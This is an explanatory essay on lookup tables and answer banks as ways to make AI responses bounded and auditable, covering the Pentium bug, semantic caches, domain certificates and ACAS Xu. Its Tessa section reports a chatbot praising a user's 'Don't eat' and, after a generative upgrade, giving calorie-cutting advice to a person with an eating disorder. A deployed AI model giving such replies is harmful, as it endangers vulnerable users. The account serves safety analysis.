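# Lookup tables and memory-based methods for bounded, auditable AI responses

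## What a lookup-based memory is and what it can promise

A lookup table is a stored list of inputs, each paired with an output. The input is called the key and the output is called the value. In a telephone directory, for example, the name is the key and the number is the value. A system that uses a lookup table finds the entry whose key matches the question and returns the stored value, rather than working out the answer. People used printed tables of sines and logarithms this way long before computers, and programmers still use tables wherever reading a stored result is quicker than computing it again.

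Some AI systems answer wholly or partly by lookup, while most current ones compute each answer from numbers learned in training. The difference matters for auditing a system or keeping it within limits, because a person can read a list of entries and delete a bad one, which nobody can do with several billion trained numbers. How much this helps depends on what the entries contain and how the system handles a question that is not in the list.

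Content-addressable memory, or associative memory, takes content as input and finds where it is stored, whereas ordinary computer memory needs a location number before it returns anything. Dudley Allen Buck proposed it as hardware in 1955. *Content-Addressable Memory (CAM) Circuits and Architectures* (Pagiamtzis and Sheikholeslami, 2006) describes the modern circuit as performing a table lookup in a single clock cycle. Network routers use it to decide where to forward each packet. In AI, the term covers any memory queried with content or part of it, so a fragment can retrieve the whole.

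### Four promises

A table can offer exact recall, a closed output set, provenance and locality. These properties are easy to confuse, but a design can have one without another, and each guarantees less than it seems to.

Exact recall means that a query identical to a stored key always returns the value stored under that key. It does not guarantee that the value is correct, so if somebody stores a wrong value, the table will return that wrong value every time.

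Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, got some divisions wrong because its lookup table contained errors. The chip used a method similar to long division, looking up each digit of the answer in the table. According to *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (December 1994), the key combined seven bits of the current remainder with four bits of the divisor, which gives 2^11, or 2,048, possible keys. The value was one of the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The negative digits let the next step correct a guess that was slightly too high, but the method cannot recover from a guess that is far off, and five cells that needed a 2 held a 0. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that three different Pentium machines got 1/824633702441 wrong. Intel estimated that the fault affected one value in 9 billion and considered it trivial, but its customers disagreed, and replacing the chips cost the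 company $475 million.

The chip always fetched exactly what the table's cells held. Intel blamed the error on a faulty script that had dropped five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), based on an examination of the chip under a microscope, instead attributes it to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition that left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmlessly. If that is right, checking every cell against the definition would not have revealed the error.

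A closed output set is a fixed list of the only outputs a system can give. If a bank's chatbot has 300 approved answers, a lawyer can read all of them before it goes into use. The list doesn't guarantee that a customer gets the right answer, however. The faulty cells in the Pentium's division table held 0, which was a permitted digit but the wrong one for those cells. A closed table also doesn't limit the whole system to a fixed list of outputs if the system combines entries. The Pentium combined five permitted digits into an enormous variety of quotients, some of them wrong, and a program that strings approved sentences together can produce a paragraph that no lawyer has read.

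Provenance is a record of which stored entries produced a given output. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the distinguishing feature of a table, since one can point to a row and match it to a particular input and output. The row number doesn't show who wrote the entry or on what evidence, so the table's keeper has to record that separately. Provenance also requires separate entries, and compression can merge them. Intel compressed its 2,048 cells into 112 rows of logic circuitry, where each row matches a pattern with some bits left open, and one such row fills 64 cells at once. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, no particular spot on the chip corresponds to the five bad cells.

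Locality means that changing one entry leaves the outputs for all unrelated inputs unchanged, so an editor can correct a wrong value without retesting everything else. The compressed Pentium table lost this property too, since a change to the row that fills 64 cells could alter as many as 64 answers. Locality does not keep related entries consistent. If a clinic's table gives the opening hours under six phrasings of the question and the hours change, a clerk who corrects one entry leaves the other five wrong, because the correction affects only that entry.

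### When no entry matches

Everything so far applies to queries that match a key. Coverage is the share of the inputs a system receives that have a matching entry in memory. For the rest, the system needs a miss rule, which determines what happens when no entry matches exactly. Four miss rules are common, and they can be illustrated with the query 3.5 on a table that has only two entries, 2→10 and 4→30.

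Under refusal, the system returns an error or a fixed message instead of an answer. All four promises still hold, because the system only outputs what somebody put in the table (the refusal message counts as one more approved output). But the system is useless outside its list, so its value depends on its coverage.

Under the nearest-entry rule the answer is 30, since 3.5 is closer to 4 than to 2. The system can still return only stored answers, and one can still name the entry responsible. But the query 1,000 also gets 30, unless the designer sets a distance beyond which the system refuses. Locality also weakens, because the entry for 4 now determines the answer to every query above 3, and adding an entry at 3.4 would change which entry answers 3.5. "Nearest" has an agreed meaning for numbers, but for sentences somebody has to choose a measure, and one that counts differing letters would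 place "Can I take this with alcohol?" only three letters from "Can I take this without alcohol?"

Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two neighbouring entries and reads the answer off it. The query lies three quarters of the way from 2 to 4, so the answer is 10 + 0.75 × (30 − 10) = 25. The table doesn't contain 25, so the outputs are no longer limited to a list of stored values, but a result between two keys stays within the range of their values. An auditor can still trace the answer to the two entries, with a weight of one quarter for the lower and three quarters for the upper. Beyond the last key there is no second neighbour. A system that simply extends the line returns 40 for the query 5, and the stored values no longer bound its output.

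The stored entries are not enough to determine whether 25 is a better answer than 30. If the true quantity rises steadily, 25 is right. If it stays at 10 and jumps to 30 at 3.9, it fits both entries just as well, and the right answer at 3.5 is 10, which neither rule produces. A guarantee about unstored inputs therefore requires knowledge of the function that the table represents. For example, the sine of an angle never changes faster than the angle itself (in radians), so a sine table with keys 0.01 apart, read by nearest entry, is never wrong by more than 0.005, apart from rounding in the stored values. Nobody has a comparable bound for answers to medical questions.

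The fourth rule combines several entries that each partly match the query, either by a vote or by a mixture in which closer matches count for more. Some image recognisers, for example, cut a picture into small groups of pixels and look up each group in its own table. A handwritten seven with an odd crossbar may match no stored picture as a whole, but if most of its pieces match pieces of stored sevens, the votes add up to "seven". In this way a memory can generalise, meaning it responds correctly to inputs that were not among the stored or training examples. Provenance and locality suffer, because an output may rest on small contributions from hundreds of entries, each of which also affects other outputs.

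### Why tables are rarely complete

A table that stores every possible input never misses. This is practical for small problems, and the Pentium's table covered all 2,048 keys that its 11 bits could form. A table that counts the ones in a 32-bit number would need about 4.3 billion entries, so programmers instead store the counts for all 256 possible bytes, look up each of the number's four bytes and add the results. This method is no longer pure lookup, because it also computes a sum.

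A lookup table that requires exact matches will miss nearly every image it is given. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, too small to show much more than a single handwritten digit, has 784 pixels with two possible values each, so there are 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236. A table of a billion pictures would hold one in 10^227 of them. Coverage of the pictures people actually submit can be far better than that fraction, because almost all possible pictures are meaningless speckle that no one will submit, just as a help desk hears the same few questions all day. Exact matches are still rare, because two people's handwritten sevens will seldom agree in all 784 pixels.

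Designers who want a small table to serve a huge range of keys often use a hash function, a formula that computes the row number from the key. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and the row number is the remainder after dividing the key by 1,000. Then 7 and 1,007 both go to row 7. This is a hash collision, and it happens because the function maps more than one key to the same row. If the row also stores the original key, the system can detect the mismatch and apply its miss rule. If the row stores only the value, a query for 1,007 returns the answer that belongs to 7 without registering a miss. A hashed table that stores only values therefore returns an answer for every input, including inputs it doesn't cover.

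### Telling a table from a computation

Auditors often see only a system's inputs and outputs, and these alone do not reveal the mechanism that produces the outputs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible hour-long typed conversation, roughly 10^1500 strings by one estimate. To reply, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person but have, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

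Someone who also knows the program's length can learn more from the tests. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows this with a counting argument. A program that computes a function stays the same length however many questions it is asked. A table needs an entry for each question it answers correctly, so the smallest table that could have passed the tests grows with the number of tests. Once that smallest table is longer than the program being tested, the program cannot be a table.

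To find the smallest table, count all its cells, keys and values alike, and call the number m. Some strings may occur more than once; say that string i fills n_i of the cells. The program may abbreviate each string with a codeword of l_i bits, and it saves space by giving the shortest codewords to the commonest strings. They cannot all be short, however. If a reader is to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, the lengths must obey the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which requires the sum of 2^(−l_i) over all the codewords to be at most 1. Minimising the total length under that constraint gives l_i = log2(m/n_i), and the table then takes up

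L_min = Σ n_i · log2(m/n_i) bits.

This is a lower bound because the routines that search the table and decode its entries also take space. When every string is different, each n_i is 1 and the bound is m · log2(m).

The post's example is a million-bit program that seems to append one thousand zeros to any string it receives. If the tester makes sure that all inputs and outputs differ, m · log2(m), where m is the number of strings, reaches a million at about 63,000. Half of those strings are inputs, so roughly 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. This figure depends on the post's definition, under which a table stores its inputs. An array like the Pentium's, where the position serves as the key, stores only values, so by the same formula it would take about 63,000 correct answers to rule one out.

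A program that passes the test may still compute a different function that happens to agree with the intended one on the inputs tried. It may also combine computation with a table. For example, to square the last digit of a number, a program can discard the other digits and look up the last one in a table of ten squares, and no number of tests will make that table longer than the program. To rule out tables anywhere inside the program, a tester has to count distinct outputs and should choose questions with varied answers, because a repeated answer adds very little to a table's length.

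A finite table with fewer entries than there are possible inputs must fail to give the right output for some input, even if it has passed every test so far, while a program that computes the function will not. In the discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, the author made this point to a commenter who doubted that the distinction matters much, since nearly all real programs mix lookup with computation and the interesting question is which algorithm a program runs. The author largely agreed about the mixing. The distinction still seems to me important for auditors, because whether a system is a table directly affects what it will do with untested inputs.

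### Trained networks have no miss

A neural network is a program that does arithmetic on its input using a large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are roughly what the developers want. The finished network runs on the weights alone, without the examples. It produces an output for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in training, so there is never a failed match to trigger a miss rule. This also lets networks generalise, often very well, to inputs that an exact-match table could not match.

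A language model, which produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, has an open set of possible outputs. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that such models commonly give every string a positive probability, so they will sometimes state falsehoods. When a model lacks the answer, the most likely continuation still looks fluent and confident, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The same text describes a remedy in which developers ask a simple question in several wordings, check whether the model is reliably right, and train it to reply "I don't know" where it is not. This imitates refusal, but the reply is still a learned output that may not appear when it should, whereas an exact-match table refuses because a comparison failed.

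A language model also lacks provenance, meaning that its answers cannot be reliably traced to their sources. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, says that models depend heavily on their training data but do not access it exactly. They can memorise training examples and reproduce them, sometimes word for word. Yet *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, finds no clear demarcation between memorisation and generalisation, so one cannot sort a model's sentences into those it recalled and those it worked out. Even when a model recites a training passage, no row holds that passage, and nobody can delete it and be sure that every other answer stays the same.

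## Chatbots that answer only from an approved set

A clinic, bank or government office that wants to control what its chatbot tells people can write all the answers in advance. Staff collect the questions they hear most often, write an answer to each, and ask a lawyer or doctor to approve the wording. The result is a lookup table whose keys are typical questions and whose values are approved answers. Users rarely type a stored question word for word, so the chatbot also needs a matcher, a program that finds the stored question closest to what the user typed.

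### From a question to a stored answer

Simple matchers look for keywords, but many newer ones use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Suppose a pharmacy's answer bank has an entry for "Can I drink alcohol with this medicine?" and a customer types "is a glass of wine ok with these tablets". The matcher computes an embedding for the customer's question and compares it with the embedding of each stored question. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space, and it equals 1 when the arrows point in the same direction. The alcohol entry might score 0.91, and an entry about taking the tablets with food might score 0.84.

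The chatbot then compares the best score with a threshold its designers chose. With a threshold of 0.88, a score of 0.91 is high enough, and the customer receives the approved answer about alcohol. If the best score were 0.80, the chatbot would send a fixed refusal or hand the conversation to a staff member.

The answer bank is a closed output set, so the chatbot sends only approved text. This guarantee holds for every possible input, even from a user trying to make the chatbot misbehave, because the program cannot compose sentences. The neural network in the matcher doesn't weaken the guarantee, since it only picks a row. However, the guarantee is weaker if an approved answer contains a blank to fill in. For example, if the answer begins with the customer's name, whatever the customer typed as a name becomes part of the output.

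An approved list does not ensure that the answer fits the question. "Yes, that's fine" may be correct for taking tablets with food but dangerous for taking them with wine, and the doctor who approved it saw it with only one of those questions. A careful writer would store "Yes, you can take these tablets with food", so that a customer who had asked about wine could see the mismatch.

### Tessa

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) funded a scripted chatbot named Tessa and withdrew it in 2023 after it gave a user dieting advice. Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course for people at risk of an eating disorder. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants, but moderators cost too much for a programme meant to reach many people. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for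 Eating Disorders* how they gave part of the moderator's role to a chatbot. They wrote an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and the ideal of a thin body, and the company X2AI supplied the software.

Tessa's table differed from a pharmacy's because Tessa asked most of the questions. The key was the current place in the script, sometimes combined with a classification of the user's comment as positive, negative or unsure, and the value was the next message. When a user asked something the script did not cover, Tessa sent a stock reply saying it had no answer yet, then returned to the script.

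Tessa received 52,129 comments from 2,409 people between September 2019 and May 2020, and seven members of the team read transcripts to find replies that did not fit. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat," and the scripted reply told her to pat herself on the back for her hard work. The team replaced that reply with one that thanked the user for thinking about the question, which no longer praised her answer but still did not address it. Another user wrote that she was only hurting herself by talking negatively about her body. The words "hurting myself" triggered a crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her own life, and the conversation then looped until she gave up.

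These messages were reasonable in themselves and were wrong only as replies to particular comments. The team removed most of the automatic praise, wrote extra replies for negative comments and switched off keyword triggers that the course did not need. After many of these changes, Chan and colleagues reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. The reviewers judged for themselves what counted as a problem, and the team did not measure how often they agreed.

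*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, a later critique, argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it also used a proprietary AI algorithm, and cites its inappropriate replies as evidence. For example, when a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. But the team had written that sentence as the standard reply to everyone at that point in the script, so a purely scripted chatbot can make the same kind of mistake. The algorithm was part of the remedy, because it classified comments by tone and let Tessa choose a gentler prewritten reply.

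The scripted course also had measurable benefits. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, though the differences were small (0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six). General symptoms of eating disorders also fell more at three months (by 0.29 standard deviations), but not at six. The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or acceptance of the thin ideal. At six months, the odds of not having developed an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with the chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Because the comparison was with a waiting list, the trial shows that the course was better than no course, but not that each reply suited the person who received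 it.

The version of Tessa that gave dieting advice in 2023 was different from the one tested in the trial. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, said the tested version could use only a limited number of prewritten responses. The vendor, by then called Cass (formerly X2AI, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023), upgraded the system in 2022. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which meant Tessa could now compose new answers.

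On 31 March 2023 NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the organisation would move from its human helpline to automated help from Tessa. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, quotes NEDA's statement that it learned of the problem on the night of Monday 29 May. NEDA took Tessa offline the next day.

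Both organisations apologised but disagreed about who was responsible. Thompson said that Cass never told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them, while Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered them. In October 2022, NEDA had already passed on screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws attributed those messages to the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written them. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023, before Maxwell saw the feature's output, but Thompson said she could not identify the incident.

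Whoever was at fault, NEDA was relying on the chatbot to send only approved messages after its supplier had changed the software so that it could send others. The trial could not have revealed this problem, because it tested the older software. NEDA could have used a simple safeguard, a separate program under its own control that compared each outgoing message with the approved list and blocked anything not on it. This would have stopped the calorie advice, provided nobody had approved it, but not the praise for not eating.

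Scripted chatbots are still in use for eating disorders. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one that organisations in both countries have deployed.

### What the threshold trades away

A chatbot's operator can reduce the number of unsuitable answers by raising the match threshold, but the chatbot will then refuse more questions. Suppose a pharmacy tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions. With a strict threshold, it answers 700 of them, and 21 of the answers (3%) are wrong for the question. With a looser threshold, it answers 850, and 68 (8%) are wrong. It cannot produce an unapproved sentence at either setting.

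The two percentages make the looser setting look better than it is. Lowering the threshold does not change which entry scores highest, so the first 700 answers stay the same, including the 21 errors. The pharmacy gains 150 more answers, of which 103 are right and 47, nearly a third, are wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for questions about opening hours, but hardly for questions about doses.

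No similarity threshold cleanly separates right matches from wrong ones. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) ran a test on 45,000 prompts and found that the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily, and that the best threshold varied widely between stored questions. A question about opening hours may have dozens of paraphrases with the same answer, while a small change to a question about a dose may call for a different one.

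Short questions are especially difficult to match. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested whether edits that change a text's meaning move its embedding further than harmless rewordings do. This was true of 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries designed to be difficult. Customers mostly type short questions, though most customers are not trying to confuse the matcher.

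### Putting a bound on wrong matches

The most direct way to estimate the matcher's error rate is to have people check a random sample of its answers. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% or more would produce 300 correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time. The 21 errors in 700 answers from the example are compatible with a true rate as high as a little over 4%. Staff should calculate this upper bound from questions they did not use to choose the threshold, since a threshold chosen because it did well on one sample will probably do worse on the next. The bound applies only while customers keep asking the same mixture of questions.

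Engineers have worked on the same problem for semantic caches, which save money by reusing a language model's earlier replies. If somebody has already asked "Which city is Canada's capital?", the cache can return the stored reply to "What is the capital of Canada?" without running the model again. The matcher works as it does in an answer bank, but the model wrote the stored replies and nobody approved them. When the cache has no good match, it sends the question to the model.

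vCache lets the operator choose a maximum error rate, written δ, and learns a separate matching rule for each stored question. Whenever the system sends a question to the model, it compares the model's new reply with the nearest stored reply and records the similarity score and whether the two replies agreed. For long replies, another language model judges whether they are equivalent. From these records vCache fits an S-shaped curve that estimates the probability p that the stored reply is correct at a given similarity. Because a few records can mislead, it uses a pessimistic estimate of p.

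It then decides at random whether to reuse the reply. Let τ be the probability of asking the model instead. Asking the model always counts as correct, so the overall probability of a correct answer is τ + (1 − τ)p. For this to be at least 1 − δ, τ must satisfy

τ ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − p).

Suppose the error limit δ is 2% and the stored reply has a probability p of 90% of being right. Then τ, the chance of generating a fresh reply, must be at least 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%. At that minimum, the cache reuses the stored reply one time in five, and a tenth of those reuses are wrong, which gives an error rate of 2%. Once p reaches 98%, the cache can reuse the reply every time. Below that level, an auditor may see the same question get a stored reply on Monday and a fresh one on Tuesday.

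Schroeder and colleagues prove that vCache answers correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chosen error limit, if the questions are independent draws from an unchanging distribution and an S-shaped curve correctly describes how accuracy rises with similarity. In experiments on chat prompts, classification tasks and up to 150,000 web searches, vCache's error rate stayed below the chosen limit. At its best, it reused replies 12.5 times as often as a cache with a single fixed threshold, or made one twenty-sixth as many errors. On the classification tasks, it was more cautious at error limits below 1.5% and did not consistently beat the fixed thresholds.

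*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026), a later comparison, supports most of this but also shows what happens when the assumptions fail. It tested several methods on five sequences of questions with error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for a total of 15 tests. Two of the sequences changed in character as they went on. The table gives the results for four methods, including the paper's own, Surplus.

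| Method | Tests within the limit (of 15) | Worst error rate, as a multiple of the limit | Share of web searches answered from the cache at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 9 | 10.3 | 23.2% (over the limit) |
| One threshold, set on the first 10% of questions | 12 | 18.0 | 5.4% |
| vCache | 14 | 1.43 | 3.5% |
| Surplus | 15 | 0.84 | 6.9% |

The threshold set on the first 10% of questions failed badly when the topics arrived one after another, because the early questions did not resemble the later ones. vCache exceeded its error limit in only one test. On the three shuffled sequences, it made only 12–55% of the errors it was allowed, partly because it does not reuse a reply until that reply's entry has at least four records of its own. Surplus reuses more replies within the same limit by sharing records among paraphrases of a question and reusing the safest matches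 first.

Surplus also keeps a running estimate of its errors without relying on either of vCache's assumptions. It picks a random share of the questions it was about to answer from the cache and sends them to the model instead. If that share is 5%, each wrong reply found in the checks represents about 19 wrong replies that users received, since 95% is 19 times 5%. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average whatever order the questions arrive in, though it can still be off by chance. Surplus stayed within its limits in tests, but there is no proof that it always will.

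The error limit applies to all questions, including those that the cache passes on. In the web-search test, vCache answered 3.5% of questions from its store. A 1% limit on errors across all questions would therefore allow more than a quarter of those stored answers to be wrong, although the measured errors were well below the limit. A customer who receives a stored answer cares about the error rate among stored answers, so an operator should ask for that figure too.

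In these guarantees, "correct" also means only that the stored reply agrees with what the model would have produced. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a reimplementation of vCache on tasks where the model was right only 8–38% of the time. Measured against the true answers, 62–92% of the cache's replies were wrong because it reproduced the model's mistakes, which its guarantee permits.

Other work tries to reuse stored replies more often. *MVR-cache* (2026) compares questions piece by piece and reuses replies more often than vCache while keeping measured errors below the same limit, but it first has to train a model to divide up the questions. Another system, Krites, uses a second language model to check possible matches in the background, so that users don't have to wait. Its main results, in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), assume a checker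 that never disagrees with the benchmark's labels, so they are an upper limit on what a real checker could achieve.

vCache's rule could also serve an approved-answer bank if doubtful questions went to a trained adviser instead of a model. The adviser would answer the customer and record whether the stored answer would have been suitable. The formula would stay the same, "correct" would mean correct in the adviser's judgement, and the chatbot itself would still send only approved text. The proof would still need its two assumptions, and the advisers would have to handle several questions about each entry before the chatbot could use it.

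### Limiting a model that writes its own answers

An organisation can't rely on an answer bank if its customers ask too many different questions to prepare for. It may prefer a language model that composes its answers, with some limit on what it can say. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical limit of this kind, meant to keep a medical chatbot, for example, from helping with tax fraud even when a user has crafted a prompt to make it do so.

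A system has a certificate for an unwanted response y at level ε if, for every prompt x, the probability that it outputs y is at most ε. It has a domain certificate if this bound holds for every response in a set of forbidden responses.

Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model to the large language model. The developers train the guide from scratch on nothing but text from the permitted subject, and it never sees the user's prompt. The large model proposes a response, and VALID compares two probabilities: L(y|x), which the large model gives the response after reading the prompt, and G(y), which the guide gives it without the prompt. If the large model finds the response far more likely than the guide does, the response is probably off-topic and VALID rejects it. For a response of N tokens (words or pieces of words), VALID accepts y only if

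L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k sets the strictness. After T rejections the system declines to answer.

The certificate follows from this test. On each attempt, the large model generates y with probability L(y|x), and VALID accepts it only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With up to T attempts, the chance that the user receives y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound does not depend on the prompt x, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

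If a medical guide model assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a ten-token answer about tax fraud, k is 2, and VALID makes one attempt, the bound is 2^20 × 0.01^10, or about 10^−14. For a ten-token medical answer with a probability of 0.05 per token, the bound is about 10^−7. This is ten million times looser, which is necessary because the system should be able to give medical answers.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer-science news and medical questions. They set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three tests, 95% of off-topic texts then had a bound below 10^−10. The medical system paired Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, with a guide model of 184 million weights. Llama 3 alone scored 73.4% on a benchmark of medical research questions. When an item counted only if VALID also accepted the correct written answer, the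 score was 66.7% with a certificate at 10^−5 and 47.7% at 10^−10.

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, which is much weaker than limiting the total probability of going off-topic. There may be trillions of ways to explain tax fraud. If each of a trillion responses has a probability of at most 10^−10, the bounds add up to 100, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate a useful total, or even list all the forbidden responses. They instead check a finite sample of off-topic texts to represent the rest.

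An answer bank can send only sentences that a reviewer has read. Every other sentence has a probability of zero, so the number of possible bad sentences doesn't matter. VALID permits on-topic sentences that nobody has read, including false ones, and a small guide model may be unable to distinguish "take this with alcohol" from "do not take this with alcohol". However, VALID can answer questions that nobody prepared for.

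Both designs can give an acceptable sentence in reply to the wrong question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a good answer about filing a tax return. The guide is not given the question, so it may also accept that answer when the user asks how often to shower. They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, as a careful writer of stored answers would.

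Other designs restrict the documents a model draws on. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up passages in a document collection and a language model writes an answer based on them. An organisation can approve the collection, but the model still composes the sentences. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes checking each answer against written policies before the user sees it and issuing a signed receipt that lists the evidence. The paper is a specification and reports no tests, so its figures, such as a reduction of at least 20% in confident errors, are targets.

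Koomullil reports tests of a system that checks answers against retrieved evidence. Language software splits an answer into claims and labels each by whether the retrieved passages support it, contradict it, do both or do neither. The system blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. On a public set of questions with deliberately inserted contradictions, the system caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler check based on embedding similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction. These results come from one dataset and the fifth version of the test protocol, after revisions to the hypotheses.

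The design also includes a computer-checked proof that the system will block an answer when the contradicted weight exceeds the limit. The proof assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't protect against claims the software mislabels. The check also can't catch errors in the approved documents.

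## Aircraft collision-avoidance tables and the neural networks proposed to replace them

The nearest-entry rule works poorly for an answer bank because nobody has a reliable measure of the distance between two sentences. It works better for aircraft collision avoidance, where positions and speeds are numbers and the system needs only a few possible outputs. Engineers have put a complete avoidance policy into a lookup table, and other researchers have trained neural networks to replace the table because it needs too much memory. Researchers can therefore compare the table and the networks on the same task, entry by entry.

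ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems intended to replace TCAS II, which warns airline pilots when another aircraft comes too close. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also command turns, and its turning logic has become a standard test problem for people who verify neural networks. They call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder.

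### How the table works

The key has seven parts: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation (τ, which is zero if they are already at the same height), and the previous advisory. The value is a set of five costs, one for each possible advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest cost. In some papers, the table stores scores instead and the system picks the highest, which is equivalent.

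Engineers compute the costs long before any flight. They start from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each situation one step later for every advisory. They also set a large cost for a near-collision and small costs for disturbing the flight. Dynamic programming then works backwards in time, so that the costs of later situations are already known when they are needed:

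C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min C(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advisory a in situation s, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the minimum is taken over the next advisory a′. Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 and a turn costs 100. If flying straight carries a 3% risk and turning carries 0.5%, the expected costs are 300 and 150, so the advisory is to turn. If the risks are 0.5% and 0.1%, the expected costs are 50 and 110, so the advisory is "clear of conflict" although a turn would be safer.

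In flight, the measured situation almost never matches a stored one exactly, so the system uses the nearest entry. MathWorks warns in *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* that a badly chosen rule for handling situations that fall between entries can cause collisions. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a further step for imperfect sensors. A filter turns the measurements into several possible situations with weights, and the system averages each advisory's costs over them and chooses the one with the lowest average. Several entries then contribute to one decision, but the output is still one of the five advisories. This step needs the cost of every advisory, because a record of only the best one could not be averaged in the same way.

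### From gigabytes to megabytes

Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of numbers for the turning logic, according to Julian and colleagues. They worked with a table that engineers had made 180 times smaller by removing entries where the values change smoothly. It covered 120 million situations and still needed over 2 GB. *Reluplex* (2017) also gives the table's size as over 2 GB. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports five tables of 944 MB each, one for each previous advisory, or 4.7 GB in total.

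The sources seem to describe different editions of the tables and different number formats. Five scores for each of 120 million situations, at four bytes per score, take 2.4 GB. Boniol and colleagues describe five tables of nearly 90 million situations each, which together would take about 4.5 GB at two bytes per score. Either version is too big for existing equipment. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to hold the table, while recent versions of one widely used flight management computer have 512 MB.

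Julian and colleagues trained a neural network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. Training for average accuracy alone gave poor results, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can reverse their order. The team therefore increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. The network then matched the table in 90–94% of the situations that called for a turn, up from 72–74%.

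In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table it was trained on. Julian and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, since the advice from a table read by nearest entry jumps at the boundaries between entries, while the network's boundaries are smooth. Differences from a table are therefore not always harmful, at least on average over the simulated encounters.

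A later version replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, to make each answer faster to compute. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, with 13,305 weights that take up about 53 kB. All 45 take up about 2.4 MB, consistent with *Reluplex*'s figure of less than 3 MB.

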